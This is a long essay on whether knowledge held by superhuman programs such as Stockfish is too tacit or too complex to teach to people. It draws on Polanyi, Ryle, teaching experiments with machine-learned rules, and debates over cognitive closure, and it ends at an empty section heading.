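# Whether some superhuman knowledge is too tacit or too complex to pass on to humans

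## What it means for knowledge to be too tacit or too complex to pass on

Stockfish is a free chess program that plays better than any human, even on an old or cheap computer. On the fastest hardware it examines more than 500 million positions a second. It plays out possible continuations, scores the positions they reach, and picks the move that leaves it best off against the strongest replies. The scores come from a neural network, a large set of numerical settings that a computer has adjusted by training on examples. Stockfish 19's network was trained on hundreds of billions of positions. Older versions also contained an evaluation that programmers had written by hand, but Stockfish 16.1 dropped it, and the network now does all the scoring.

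Suppose the chess program Stockfish gives up a rook for no visible gain, and a grandmaster wants to know why. The program can display the moves it expects to follow and a score that reflects its likelihood of winning. The grandmaster can play through those moves but would then want to know the reason for each one, and the program examined and discarded millions of other positions along the way. A printout of all those positions with their scores would fully record how the program arrived at the move, but reading it would not make anyone better at chess.

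Cases like this lead people to say that some of what machines know cannot be taught. Philosophers had long argued about a similar claim for human skill, using cyclists and doctors as examples. Both claims are about transmission, which means passing knowledge on so that the learner can use it on new cases without the teacher's help. Transmission requires more than verification, which means establishing that a result is correct. A grandmaster who follows a forced checkmate to its end has verified the program's move, but may still not know when to try something similar in another game.

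### Four reasons why teaching may fail

Knowledge is tacit when the knower shows it in action but does not, or cannot, put it into words. The usual example is a cyclist who stays upright without knowing how.

Knowledge can also be too complex to pass on, because stating it in full would take more length than any learner could absorb. The chess engine Stockfish is open source, so anyone can inspect every number in its network. The knowledge in that network is hard to pass on because it is complex, not because it is secret or can't be stated.

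Some problems may also be computationally irreducible, meaning that no way of reaching the answer is much shorter than the computation itself. A teacher could give the learner the answer or the instructions for computing it, but could not offer an insight that would save the learner the work.

Finally, the learner may lack the concepts needed to understand the explanation. *LLMs and practical knowledge* (Smith, 2024) recounts an example from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, in which novice radiologists attend lectures on how to interpret X-ray pictures. They need the expert's explanations to see the structures in a picture, but the explanations make sense only as they learn to see those structures. The two abilities have to develop together, so on the first day the novices understand little of the lecture, however clear it is.

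These obstacles call for different treatment, and someone who confuses them will draw the wrong conclusion from a failed lesson. When experts can't explain what they are doing, an observer may be able to work it out. Someone may find a shorter version of a long explanation, or pick out its most important part. Students can learn unfamiliar concepts over time, as they do in radiology. Better teaching could help in every case except where no shortcut exists. A chess program could present several of these obstacles at once if its network is too large for a person to take in and its scores rest on patterns that chess players have no words for.

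### Speed is not knowledge

Alternatively, the program may know nothing a grandmaster doesn't and simply examine more positions. If its whole advantage came from looking further ahead, the only lesson to teach would be to do the same, which no human brain could. That limit on human speed would tell us little about whether superhuman knowledge can be taught, because the program would have none.

A rough way to separate knowledge from calculation is to limit the computation and see how much of the program's advantage remains. Stockfish beats everyone even on low-end hardware, but this is only weak evidence of superior knowledge, because even a low-end computer examines far more positions than a person can. Comparing versions of the program gives better evidence. Someone who moves from Stockfish 14 to Stockfish 17 can analyse games at least six times faster at roughly the same quality. Some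 of that gain may come from code that runs faster. But better judgement of positions, or of which continuations to examine, would also let a program find good moves with less searching, and one would hope to teach that kind of improvement to people. The learned evaluation is therefore a better candidate for superhuman knowledge than most of the millions of positions the program calculates.

### Polanyi: knowing more than one can tell

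The term "tacit" in these discussions comes from Polanyi. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) starts from the observation that people who can cycle or swim usually cannot tell how they keep their balance or stay afloat. They may even have an entirely wrong idea of how they do it and still go on cycling. Polanyi's best-known wording of the idea, "we can know more than we can tell," is from *The Tacit Dimension*.

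Recognition works the same way. A description of a friend's face will usually fit millions of strangers, yet one could tell the friend from all of them at a glance. The British police at the time had a file of 550 facial features on slides, from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but they used the result only as one clue among others. Polanyi thought the lists of symptoms in medical textbooks were useless to students who had not learned to apply them at the bedside.

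Polanyi explained this by distinguishing two kinds of awareness, focal and subsidiary. A batsman has focal awareness of the ball and subsidiary awareness of the bat, and he misses the stroke if he looks at the bat. Similarly, someone walking blindfolded with a stick at first feels it jerk against the palm, but with practice begins to feel the objects at its far end. The walker is then aware of the jerks only through what they reveal. Polanyi held that nobody can have both kinds of awareness of the same thing at once. If he is right, experts cannot simply watch themselves at work and report what they do, because watching disrupts the work.

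Polanyi's own evidence suggests that the strength of this "cannot" varies. In one experiment, psychologists flashed nonsense syllables at people and followed certain syllables with an electric shock. The subjects came to expect the shock at the right syllables, yet named the wrong ones when asked. In a later version, some subjects consciously worked out how to avoid the shocks. In another experiment, people learned to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscular twitch too slight for them to feel, which no amount of introspection would have found. But in each experiment the psychologists knew which syllables or which muscle mattered, so knowledge can be tacit for the person who has it and still be accessible to an observer with the right instruments.

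Polanyi accepted that studies of movement can identify parts of a skill and that this can help in training. He denied that the parts add up to the skill, since the pupil must still discover how to coordinate them. To the objection that people teach skills all the time, he replied that wherever a lesson depends on the pupil's own intelligent effort, the pupil has found out something the teacher could not say. Even if he is right, the pupil still learns the skill. Nearly all of Polanyi's examples are of knowledge that people routinely pass on through guided practice. So we need a further argument to get from "the expert cannot say it" to "nobody can learn it", and his work does not supply one.

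### Ryle, and whether knowing how is knowing facts

In *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945), the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle asked what happens when an expert does say everything. He imagined a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule, maxim and trick that comes to mind. The opponent learns them all by heart but still plays stupidly, because he doesn't see which maxim fits the position, or sees it and can't apply it. Another maxim about when to use the others wouldn't help, since he would have to apply that one too.

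The regress comes from a puzzle by Lewis Carroll. A pupil accepts the premises of an argument but fails to see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds another premise, that if the first ones are true then so is the conclusion. The pupil accepts this too but still doesn't see that the conclusion follows, and the teacher can go on adding premises forever. The pupil lacks the ability to infer some truths from others, and no extra truth can replace that ability. Ryle concluded that knowing how to do something is not a matter of knowing that certain things are true.

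Ryle also held that one can always explain why a skilled person tends to succeed, "in principle, if not in practice", so he should not be read as saying that skill is inexplicable. His point was that a person can have the explanation and still lack the skill.

Ryle's view prevailed among philosophers until Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson attacked it in 2001. They defended intellectualism, the view that knowing how to swim is knowing a fact about some way of swimming, namely that it is a way for oneself to swim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* describes the debate that followed. Intellectualists answer the regress argument by saying that people can use knowledge without deliberately contemplating it, as when someone leaving a room turns the doorknob without thinking about doors. A harder objection is that a pupil could know the relevant fact and still not know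 how to swim. For example, an instructor might point to a swimmer and truly tell the pupil, "You could swim that way too." The pupil may believe this but still does not know how to swim.

Intellectualists commonly reply that the pupil knows the right fact in the wrong manner. To know how to swim, one must grasp the way of swimming under a "practical mode of presentation", which watching from the side does not provide. Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argued that this does not solve the problem, and other critics suspect that the phrase is just another name for know-how. Carlotta Pavese has tried to clarify it by comparing a practical mode of presentation to a computer program, which breaks a task down into steps that the machine can already execute. Whether or not the comparison succeeds in defending intellectualism, it describes well how a successful explanation works.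 An explanation helps a learner when it ends in steps that the learner can perform, so the same text may help one person and not another.

The dispute matters less for teaching than its intensity suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that some intellectualists accept that not every kind of factual knowledge can be passed on by telling, and Ryle never denied that people can learn chess. On either view, someone learning to swim needs more than true sentences, and will probably get it by practising in the water.

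### Too hard for whom, in what time, and by what standard?

In 1978 the American grandmaster Walter Browne played a king and queen against the king and rook of Belle, a chess program. The ending is a theoretical win for the queen. Belle had an endgame tablebase, a database that gives the result with perfect play and the best move for every position with few pieces. The programmer Ken Thompson had worked backwards from checkmate to solve the positions for this ending, which number 1,900,000 according to ChessBase, a chess software company. Browne had fifty moves to capture the rook or give mate, or the game would count as a draw. He conceded the draw after 45 moves, according to *Browne v Belle*, by the chess blogger DavidMMIX. In a rematch, *Mark Rubery Chess* reports, a better-prepared Browne won the rook on move 50, the last that the rule allowed.

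The claim that a human cannot learn this ending is neither true nor false until it specifies which human, how much time they have, and what counts as having learned it. The first game suggests that the ending was too complex for a grandmaster without special preparation to win within fifty moves, but with preparation the same grandmaster, Browne, did so. He did not play as well as the tablebase in either game, since perfect play needs at most 31 moves. The answer may change again for an ordinary club player. Rubery wondered how many players in the country would feel confident of winning even from a position where mate was 19 moves away. Two games are limited evidence, and one win does not establish that Browne could have repeated it from other starting positions.

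People sometimes have only seconds to apply what they have been told. The sociologist Harry Collins has pointed out that physics can in principle explain how to ride a bicycle, but that people cannot calculate fast enough to use the rules while riding. An engineer building a bicycle-riding robot might find the same rules very useful.

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, states the pessimistic claim in nearly its strongest possible form, without fixing any of these things. Cheng argues by contradiction about large language models, the programs behind chatbots. If people could fully explain such a model, a set of human-readable rules would describe its behaviour on every possible input. Those rules would amount to an expert system, the sort of program that engineers in the 1980s built by interviewing specialists and writing down their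 answers as "if this, then that". But expert systems are much weaker than language models, so Cheng concludes that no such rules exist and that whatever makes the models valuable must lie in the part nobody can explain.

The comparison with expert systems is flawed. The weakness of the ones engineers built doesn't show that every possible set of readable rules is weak, because those systems contained only what some people managed to write down in some decades by a particular method. Describing every output is also an extreme standard. A student who learned a tenth of what a model can do would fail it completely, despite having learned something valuable.

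Cheng's second argument doesn't depend on the history. In the ancient Chinese story of Cook Ding, a butcher of legendary skill, the correct angle of the wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force of the last stroke. Cheng argues that separate rules cannot capture quantities that continuously depend on one another, so no text, however long, could record such knowledge. That doesn't seem to follow, because each planet pulls continuously on all the others, yet a few lines of equations describe how they move. The story does show that lists of "if this, then that" rules suit such skills badly, and that an apprentice with a perfect description of the cut would still have to practise it.

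Anyone judging whether knowledge is too tacit or too complex to pass on should first decide what would count as successful teaching, for which learner and in how much time, and ask whether there is good reason to think anything is beyond human understanding in principle. They should then find out whether the knower can say what it knows, first by asking it and, if that fails, by drawing the knowledge out in other ways. If this produces an explanation, its length matters, so they need to estimate how much a learner can take in and how short the explanation could become. It is worth looking for proof that no shortcut exists only if the explanation stays long despite efforts to shorten it, because such proofs are hard to find and a failure to find a shortcut is easily mistaken for one. They should then check their estimates against what happened when people tried to learn from machines that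 outplay them, or to shorten proofs that machines had found.

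## Choosing a test that shows knowledge has been passed on

A grandmaster studies Stockfish's rook sacrifices and says that they now make sense. The least demanding test of this is whether the grandmaster accepts that the sacrifices are sound, but anyone who trusts Stockfish can pass it without learning anything. Accepting a verified answer is enough for many purposes, though mathematicians disagree about whether a proof that no human has read should count as knowledge.

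A harder test is to show the grandmaster new positions and ask what Stockfish would play. This is convenient because Stockfish supplies the answers. But the grandmaster might notice that Stockfish often pushes a certain pawn and correctly predict the push without knowing what it achieves. And if Stockfish has a weakness, a learner who reproduces its mistakes will score higher than one who avoids them.

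The grandmaster could instead play the new positions with the program switched off. Success at this is necessary and sufficient to show that the knowledge has been passed on. Extending the idea to kinds of position the lesson never covered, or teaching it to a pupil who then passes the same test, would be impressive, but neither should be required. Most competent doctors never add anything to medicine, and hardly any of Polanyi's cyclists could teach in words how to ride, though they had learned to do it themselves.

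### Michie's ultra-strong criterion

In 1988 the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed three criteria for machine learning. A program meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve as it receives more data. To meet the strong criterion, it must also state what it has learned in symbolic form, such as rules that a person can read. To meet the ultra-strong criterion, it must also teach people what it has learned, and they must then perform better than people who have studied only the data. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues later turned these criteria into an experiment in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018).

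Stockfish's network meets only the weak criterion, since nobody can read its numbers as rules. A chatbot that explains its answers in fluent English is harder to classify, because the explanation may not describe what its network has learned. The ultra-strong criterion avoids that question because it depends on how well the learner performs after being taught. It also requires a comparison with people who study the same examples unaided, since people improve with practice and almost any lesson would otherwise seem to work.

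According to Muggleton and colleagues, nobody had previously tried to apply the criterion, mainly because nobody had a measurable definition of comprehension. They took one from school reading tests. By this definition, people comprehend a set of rules to the extent that they can correctly classify new, randomly drawn cases after studying the rules briefly and without looking at them again.

The experiment used the relation "grandparent", disguised as a rule about exothermic reactions in an invented chemistry. A program called Metagol worked out the rule from examples. Of 43 cognitive science students, 22 first tried to do the same, and only one succeeded. The 21 who failed averaged 1.76 out of 7 on questions about new cases, then 5.24 on a matching set after reading Metagol's version of the rule. A second group did an unrelated task instead of looking for the rule and averaged 4.33 after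 reading Metagol's version, so practice cannot explain most of the improvement.

The result has some weaknesses. Five of the seven questions asked only whether a relation held, so a student tossing a coin would get 2.5 of them right on average. The first group scored less than that before reading the rules, perhaps because students could answer "don't know". Part of their gain may therefore come from being more willing to answer. In another experiment in the same paper, the rules appeared again beside the first question. If that happened here too, the students were partly following instructions in front of them.

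Even so, the experiment is a clear example of a rule that people could rarely find but could mostly use once they had it. The same may be true of some superhuman discoveries. But everyone already has the concept "grandparent", and recognising it seems to help, whereas a machine's discovery may have no familiar name. In the other experiment, students who named the grandparent relation correctly averaged 6.56 out of 7, against 5.04 for those who gave it a wrong name.

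### When an explanation makes people worse

In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020), Ai, Muggleton and colleagues measured the effect of a machine's explanation as the average score of people who had studied the explanation minus the average score of people who had studied only examples. They called the explanation harmful if the difference was negative.

Their program learned to win at noughts and crosses. Many adults already play it well, and three early trials showed no consistent effect, so the researchers disguised it as the Island Game. Two players take turns claiming nine territories on three islands. A player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The winning combinations match those of noughts and crosses, but the layout hides this.

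Participants chose moves in 15 positions, trained on nine, and then chose moves in 15 more. All were told which training moves were right, and half also saw explanations in words and pictures based on the program's rules. One rule concerned pairs, meaning two marks in a line whose third space is empty. To win in two moves, a player should make a move that leaves them with two pairs and the opponent with none, because the opponent can block only one pair.

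The main analysis covered 58 people recruited online, 29 in each group. The explanations made no difference in positions that could be won in one move. They helped in positions that took two moves to win (p = 0.028, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect). In positions that took three moves, people played worse after reading them (p = 0.005).

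Ai and colleagues suggest that an explanation helps only inside a "cognitive window", meaning that it is short enough to absorb and takes less mental effort to use than solving the problem directly. People can see a one-move win without a rule. The rule for three-move wins had seven clauses when written out in full, but the online participants' descriptions of their own play rarely covered more than two. They may have learned part of the rule and been misled by it. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) describes a similar suggestion by Michie, the "human window", in which programs suit human understanding when they strike the right balance between how much a person must store and how much they must compute.

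The evidence for harm is stronger than the evidence for benefit. Testing three kinds of position makes it more likely that at least one result will look significant by chance. A common correction lowers the threshold for p from 0.05 to about 0.017, and only the harmful effect meets it. The researchers also restricted this analysis to people with middling first scores. The final positions were rotated and flipped versions of the first 15, so we don't know whether the improvement would extend to unfamiliar ones.

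Participants also had to describe the strategy behind some of their moves. Nobody described the three-move strategy well, yet a small group of students who had seen the explanations got 14 of the 19 three-move choices they had to describe right. Some of those may have been lucky, but the students would have earned no credit for them on a test of what they could put into words.

A later experiment studied a more widely useful skill, finding a fault with as few tests as possible. The best test is usually the one that comes closest to halving the number of possible faults. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) trained people on electrical circuits, then tested them on circuits, blocked water pipes and searching an ordered list to see whether the strategy carried over. Of 144 people, 40 practised without explanations, 62 read explanations that language models had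 written from a program's learned rules, and 42 read short explanations by experts. The groups did not differ significantly on any of the three tasks. In an exploratory analysis of the 56 people who had started well, the experts' explanations helped with circuits, but the language models' explanations did not.

The halving strategy fits in one sentence, so this result doesn't show that it can't be taught. The lessons may have been poor, or the groups too small to detect a gain. An experiment with 40 people in one group and 62 in the other would miss a moderate gain of half a standard deviation about three times in ten.

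AI judges preferred the AI-written explanations to the templates from earlier teaching experiments, including the Island Game. Ai and colleagues think the judges did not penalise explanations for being too complex for the task. The models they used date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may write better lessons, but high marks from another model would not show that they do.

### The feeling of understanding

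Learners are not reliable judges of their own understanding either. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they understood the workings of 48 things such as zips and can openers. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, the participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items, answered a question that depended on the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings were lower once they had tried to explain, an effect Rozenblit and Keil called the illusion of explanatory depth. Keil recalled in *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (2010) that people asked to explain a lock, a flush toilet or a bicycle may produce only one or two correct components.

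The illusion is stronger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. This may be partly because people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how it works, as *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests. The basic effect seems robust. *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024) found it again across three studies with 607 people. But some of the fall in ratings may reflect a general loss of confidence, not just the gap that a person has just discovered. In experiments for *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, people who explained one thing, such as a zip, also lowered their ratings for unrelated things, such as how snow forms.

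Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same illusion in people who had read explanations of an AI system that predicted whether borrowers would default on a loan. The 107 online participants first saw only the system's predictions, and rated their understanding at 4.33 out of 7 on average. The average rose to 4.75 after they saw explanations of the predictions. It hardly changed when they wrote down how they thought the system worked, or when they took a test on predicting its output. They got an average of 2.66 of the 8 test questions right, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. Their rating fell, to 3.64, only after they saw their results.

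So asking people to explain themselves may not be enough to reveal the illusion. But it did lower the ratings in a parallel study, where a moderator watched the 40 participants and they spent longer on each task. Everyone in both studies saw the explanations before the test, so we can't tell from the low scores whether the explanations helped a little or not at all.

### Convincing explanations that misdescribe the system

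The loan explanations divided each prediction among the applicant's characteristics. For one applicant, having three or more dependants lowered the estimated risk by 7 percentage points from a starting value of 32%. Characteristics can interact in such a model, so the same number of dependants might matter much less for someone with a different credit history. Even if the figures are right for every applicant, a reader might wrongly infer a general rule that people with large families are safe borrowers.

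Other explanations are wrong even about the single case they describe. Suppose a commentator says that Stockfish moved a knight to control the centre, when the move works only because it prevents a check six moves later. One can test the explanation by changing the position so that the knight move would still control the centre but the check is no longer possible. If Stockfish now chooses a different move, the explanation was probably wrong.

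The wrong explanation might still improve a learner's chess, because controlling the centre is often a good idea. But the learner would have gained chess knowledge that any coach could have taught. A rise in the learner's score is therefore not enough to show that they have acquired the program's knowledge.

### Designing the test

A researcher who wants to know whether club players can learn Stockfish's rook sacrifices could collect positions in which such a sacrifice is the best move and set many of them aside for testing, so that no lesson uses them. The test positions should come from different games than the lesson positions, because players could solve near copies from memory. The test also needs positions in which a sacrifice is tempting but wrong. Players who have just had a lesson on sacrifices will tend to make them too often, and without such positions they would score well for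 doing so.

All the players take a first test, which gives each of them a baseline and shows whether they have room to improve. The researcher then assigns them to groups at random. Giving the lesson only to the worst scorers would be misleading, since some of them had a bad day and would do better next time even without it.

One group studies the training positions with explanations drawn from the chess program. The control group studies the same positions for the same time and sees the best moves, but gets no explanations. A useful third group would read explanations by a good human coach who has not consulted the program. If the third group improves as much as the first, the program's explanations may have taught chess, but there is no evidence that they taught anything only the program knew.

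Players should take the final test without the program or their notes. According to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, people may count whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI as their own knowledge. Players who can consult the program may therefore not notice how much they depend on it. Examiners can still use the program's analysis to mark the test, but they should give nearly full credit to any move nearly as good as its first choice, or the test will reward players for imitating the program.

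The players should then take another test on new positions some weeks later. Neither the chemistry experiment nor the two by Ai and colleagues included a delayed test. The chemistry experiment took about 20 minutes, so it does not show whether the students could still use the rule the next day.

### How many problems the test needs

Large groups are impractical when the learners are grandmasters, as in the study that used the chess program AlphaZero to teach them, so the number of problems each player attempts matters a great deal. Suppose a player used to solve half of a certain kind of problem and solves 7 out of 10 after a lesson. If the lesson did nothing, each problem is like the toss of a fair coin. Ten tosses can come out in 1,024 equally likely ways, and 176 of them contain seven or more heads, so an unchanged player would do at least this well 17% of the time. The same success rate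 is more convincing in a longer test, because luck alone would produce 14 or more out of 20 about 6% of the time, and 28 or more out of 40 less than 1% of the time.

A short test is also likely to miss a real improvement. Suppose the researcher accepts a score as evidence only if a player who hadn't improved would reach it less than 5% of the time. With 10 problems, that means at least 9 right. A player who had improved from 50% to 70% would reach that score only 15% of the time. With 40 problems, the pass mark is 26, and the same player would reach it about 80% of the time.

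These figures assume that the researcher knows the player's earlier success rate exactly. In practice, the researcher estimates it from another test, whose result also depends partly on luck. To have the same 80% chance of detecting the improvement, the researcher then needs about 70 problems before the lesson and 70 after it. If the true improvement is only from 50% to 60%, each test needs about 300 problems.

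Results from one player are also weak evidence of how the lesson would work for others. If a researcher can collect 400 answers in total, testing 40 players on 10 problems each will usually measure the lesson's average effect more precisely than testing 10 players on 40 each, because players differ in how much they learn. Adding problems reduces only the effect of luck, so the researcher still needs the control group to find out how much of the improvement came from practice.

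## Whether anything is beyond human understanding in principle

If players fail a well-designed test, the researcher learns only that these players did not pick up this skill from this lesson in the time they had. Someone who calls a body of knowledge "beyond human understanding" is making a broader claim, which may be that nobody will understand it in the time available, or that nobody ever could, however long they studied and whatever help they had.

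Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, argues that some differences in quantity are so vast that we should treat them as differences in kind. He compares reading one 400-page book, which takes a few days, with reading every possible 400-page book, which is also a finite task but one that nobody will ever finish. Similarly, nobody knows whether White can force a win in chess, although the answer follows from rules that a child can learn.

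The claim that nobody could ever understand something is harder to establish. Vlerick and Boudry (2017) give three requirements for it in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*. First, the obstacle must lie in the human mind. The edge of the visible universe doesn't qualify, because a being with a better brain couldn't see past it either. Second, the obstacle must hold in principle, so a lack of time, money or interest doesn't count. Third, it must be total, so that people could never arrive at a true theory of the thing.

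### Deutsch's argument that people can understand anything

David Deutsch, the physicist who founded the field of quantum computation, denies that anything is beyond human understanding in principle. He thinks people are universal explainers, meaning they can explain anything that has an explanation.

A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. Even a machine that reads and writes one symbol at a time, following a fixed table of rules, can be universal, and a person with a pencil can follow such a table. *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (Deutsch, 2019) maintains that all thinking is a form of computation. If so, a superhuman thinker can't perform any kind of step that a human can't, and can only work faster or remember more.

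People can make up for limited memory by writing, which gives them as much memory as they have paper, and for limited speed by using computers. Deutsch borrows Einstein's remark "My pencil and I are more clever than I" in a passage from his book *The Beginning of Infinity* that opens the online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*.

The argument also depends on explanations being finite, because no amount of paper could hold an infinite one. This assumption seems safe. A machine has finite memory, so it could print any explanation it has as a finite text, which a person could work through line by line.

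A critic may still suspect that the person would lack some capacity that paper and time cannot supply. Deutsch replies in the book that this amounts to saying the world is not explicable, and he compares it to believing in a realm of gods. But an explanation that only some minds can use is still an explanation. Such a limit need not be supernatural either, since there is nothing supernatural about dogs being unable to use our explanations.

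Deutsch gives a better reply in *David Deutsch*, an interview by Dwarkesh Patel. Suppose mathematical insight depends on a special brain region that someone is born without. The region exchanges electrical and chemical signals with the rest of the brain, so a device that computed the same signals could do its job and give the person the insight. This may well be true, but someone who needs such a device to understand an explanation has not learned from the explanation alone. Deutsch also guesses that intricate changes to an ape's neurons could give it a fully human intellect. By that standard, quantum theory isn't beyond apes either, so the standard is of little use to a teacher.

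Patel asked whether the thesis covers everyone. He said that between 21% and 24% of American adults score at the lowest level of a literacy survey, where people cannot add up a bank deposit slip. Deutsch answered that all of them except some people with brain damage could learn quantum computing, but that they might first have to learn much of an unfamiliar culture. He compared them to someone who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want to enough to learn it. Deutsch's thesis is therefore compatible with a particular person never understanding a particular thing.

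### Does following every line amount to understanding?

One participant in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* imagines going back to explain some semiconductor physics to his kindergarten self. The child could have learned to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic, the rules for combining "true" and "false" on which computers run, so he could have carried out any computation one step at a time. But he would have had no idea why he was doing it. If he had forgotten a part, he couldn't have worked it out again, and he might not have noticed it was missing.

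People can also understand a function without being able to compute all its values. Another participant mentions the Ackermann function, whose definition takes three short lines but which grows so fast that its value for the inputs 4 and 2 already has 19,729 digits. Someone with an endless notebook and endless time could compute its value for 5 and 5 without understanding the function any better. Yet a student who knows the definition can explain why the values become so large without computing any of the large ones.

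Being able to compute anything is therefore not the same as being able to understand anything. Deutsch may agree. As a third participant points out, he argues separately that no explanation could be closed to us, and he would hardly need to if computation were enough. But that separate argument, the one about gods, is the weakest part of his case.

Aaronson suggests that the child lacks a method in their head for answering a large range of questions in a reasonable amount of time. Knowing Spanish, or the rules of bridge, means having such a method. Someone who spends a century working through a printout to find each answer will get the answers right but does not have one.

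Still, the child grew up to understand semiconductors, partly because his brain matured and partly because he spent years learning the concepts he had lacked, as novice radiologists do. An adult faced with a superhuman explanation might also need to learn missing concepts first. The argument from universal computers sets no limit on how long that would take, so it could be five years or five thousand.

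### When "in principle" means longer than a life

Deutsch accepts that time sets limits. He told Patel that some travelling salesman problems, which involve finding the shortest route through a set of cities, would take longer to solve than the age of the universe. Computational complexity theory studies such limits by analysing how the time and memory a problem requires grow with its size.

Aaronson takes an example from a 1956 letter by the logician Kurt Gödel. A computer could find any proof 1,000 binary digits long by trying every string of that length. But there are 2<sup>1000</sup> such strings, or about 10<sup>301</sup>, and a computer that had tested a billion billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have tried fewer than 10<sup>36</sup>.

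The proof is short, which weakens this objection to Deutsch. A thousand binary digits fill about two lines of print, and once a machine has found the proof, a person only has to read it. Similarly, most people would struggle to factor 1591 in their heads but could quickly check that 43 times 37 is 1591. Almost all complexity theorists believe that finding an answer is sometimes vastly harder than checking it, though nobody has proved this. If they are right, some discoveries will need superhuman resources even though learning about them does not.

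The objection from complexity is stronger when the explanation is long. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would read about 2.2 billion words in fifty years. A trillion-word explanation would take more than 450 times as long to read, even if every sentence were easy.

So even though every explanation is finite, some may be too long for humans to understand. Aaronson imagines a table that lists every conversation two people could have, up to some generous length, with a sensible next remark for each. A computer could pass for human by looking up its replies in this table, which is finite but far too big for the observable universe. Aaronson uses the table to argue that people who say no computer could ever pass for human must instead claim that no program of a feasible size could. Claims about human understanding need the same kind of limit on what is feasible, as the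 claim about Browne's queen ending did.

### The case for cognitive closure

Other thinkers hold that some truths would stay out of reach even with unlimited time. Many of them argue by analogy with other animals. In a passage from Scientific American's *Is Science Infinite?*, the astronomer Martin Rees suggests that fully understanding physical reality might require concepts we are as unaware of as monkeys are of Darwinism.

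The linguist Noam Chomsky proposes a mechanism for such a limit. He thinks that children are born with a language faculty that suits them to learn some grammars and not others, and that science depends on a similar inborn faculty. He calls questions within this second faculty's reach "problems", as the mechanism of heredity was before the discovery of the structure of DNA. He calls questions outside it "mysteries", which humans will never answer, although scientists of another species might.

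The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that every possible mind has limits on what it can think. Vlerick (2014) sets out his reasoning in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*. Anything that can learn must have some built-in structure, since things without it, such as bricks, learn nothing. Any such structure restricts what its owner can think, so there are truths that humans are not equipped to think. If Fodor is right, a superhuman machine has limits too, though they may differ from ours.

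Unlike Chomsky and Fodor, the philosopher Colin McGinn identifies particular truths that he thinks humans can't reach. He calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts can't lead it to understand that property. His main example is whatever property of the brain gives rise to consciousness, and he adds free will, the self and meaning. McGinn thinks these things have natural explanations. But humans, in his view, understand a subject only by breaking it down into simple elements and finding the laws by which they combine, as geometry does with lines and planes. He thinks conscious states are not combinations of brain parts in this sense, so the method fails. If he is right, a machine that forms concepts differently might know how consciousness arises but be unable to explain it to us.

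The analogy with animals shows that a brain can have limits on what it can understand, but not that ours does. Monkeys cannot follow a verbal explanation of anything, whereas people have learned to follow explanations of things very remote from their ancestors' lives, and can ask about things they do not yet understand. But a monkey cannot notice what it is missing, and we might not be able to either.

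### Vlerick and Boudry's reply

McGinn describes how the head spins when one tries to see how grey matter could produce experience. Vlerick and Boudry argue that this suggests only that people would find the true theory hard to grasp, which they call psychological closure, and not that people could never arrive at it, which they call representational closure. Quantum mechanics is hard to grasp in this way. It allows a particle to be at two locations at once, which physicists find as baffling as anyone else does, yet they use the theory to make extremely accurate predictions.

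*The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) gives the example of a tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube. Probably nobody can picture one, but a pupil can work out how many corners it has. A line has 2 ends, a square has 4 corners and a cube has 8. Each new dimension doubles the number, so a tesseract has 16. The pupil can go on to five or six dimensions without help, and so learns something usable about objects that nobody can visualise.

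Vlerick replies to Fodor and Chomsky that limits on how people represent things need not limit which things they can represent. One creature might locate a point by its coordinates, and another by dividing space into smaller and smaller squares. Even if neither could use the other's method, both could locate the same point as precisely as they liked. Similarly, people might be unable to understand a superhuman machine's knowledge in the machine's own terms but still be able to use a translation of it.

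People can also extend their abilities with tools. McGinn remarks that humans can walk and swim but had better not try to fly, and Vlerick answers that they fly in aeroplanes. Writing, mathematics, computers and institutions extend thought in a similar way. Boudry and colleagues think it likely that no single scientist understands every detail of the 2012 discovery of the Higgs boson particle, but that the scientific community does. They expect that if science has limits, it will slow down as costs rise rather than stop suddenly. They challenge their opponents to show, for any supposed mystery, that no possible combination of tools would bring people closer to a solution.

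This argument is persuasive for science as a whole, but it settles less about teaching. Vlerick also compares the assisted mind to a man operating a crane, who can lift a ton with it but is no stronger when he climbs down. If the tools include a superhuman AI that does the thinking, people with tools trivially understand whatever the AI understands, though they may fail a test with it switched off. Aaronson raises a related difficulty by asking why pencil and paper should count as part of human ability if a computer does not. There seems to be no general answer, since a surgeon may have to manage without notes while an engineer can look things up.

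Nobody could meet the challenge to rule out every possible tool, because nobody knows what tools people will invent. Vlerick and Boudry show that the usual arguments don't establish that anything is closed to the human mind, though they acknowledge that they haven't shown the mind is open to everything.

### Yampolskiy's choice between accuracy and comprehensibility

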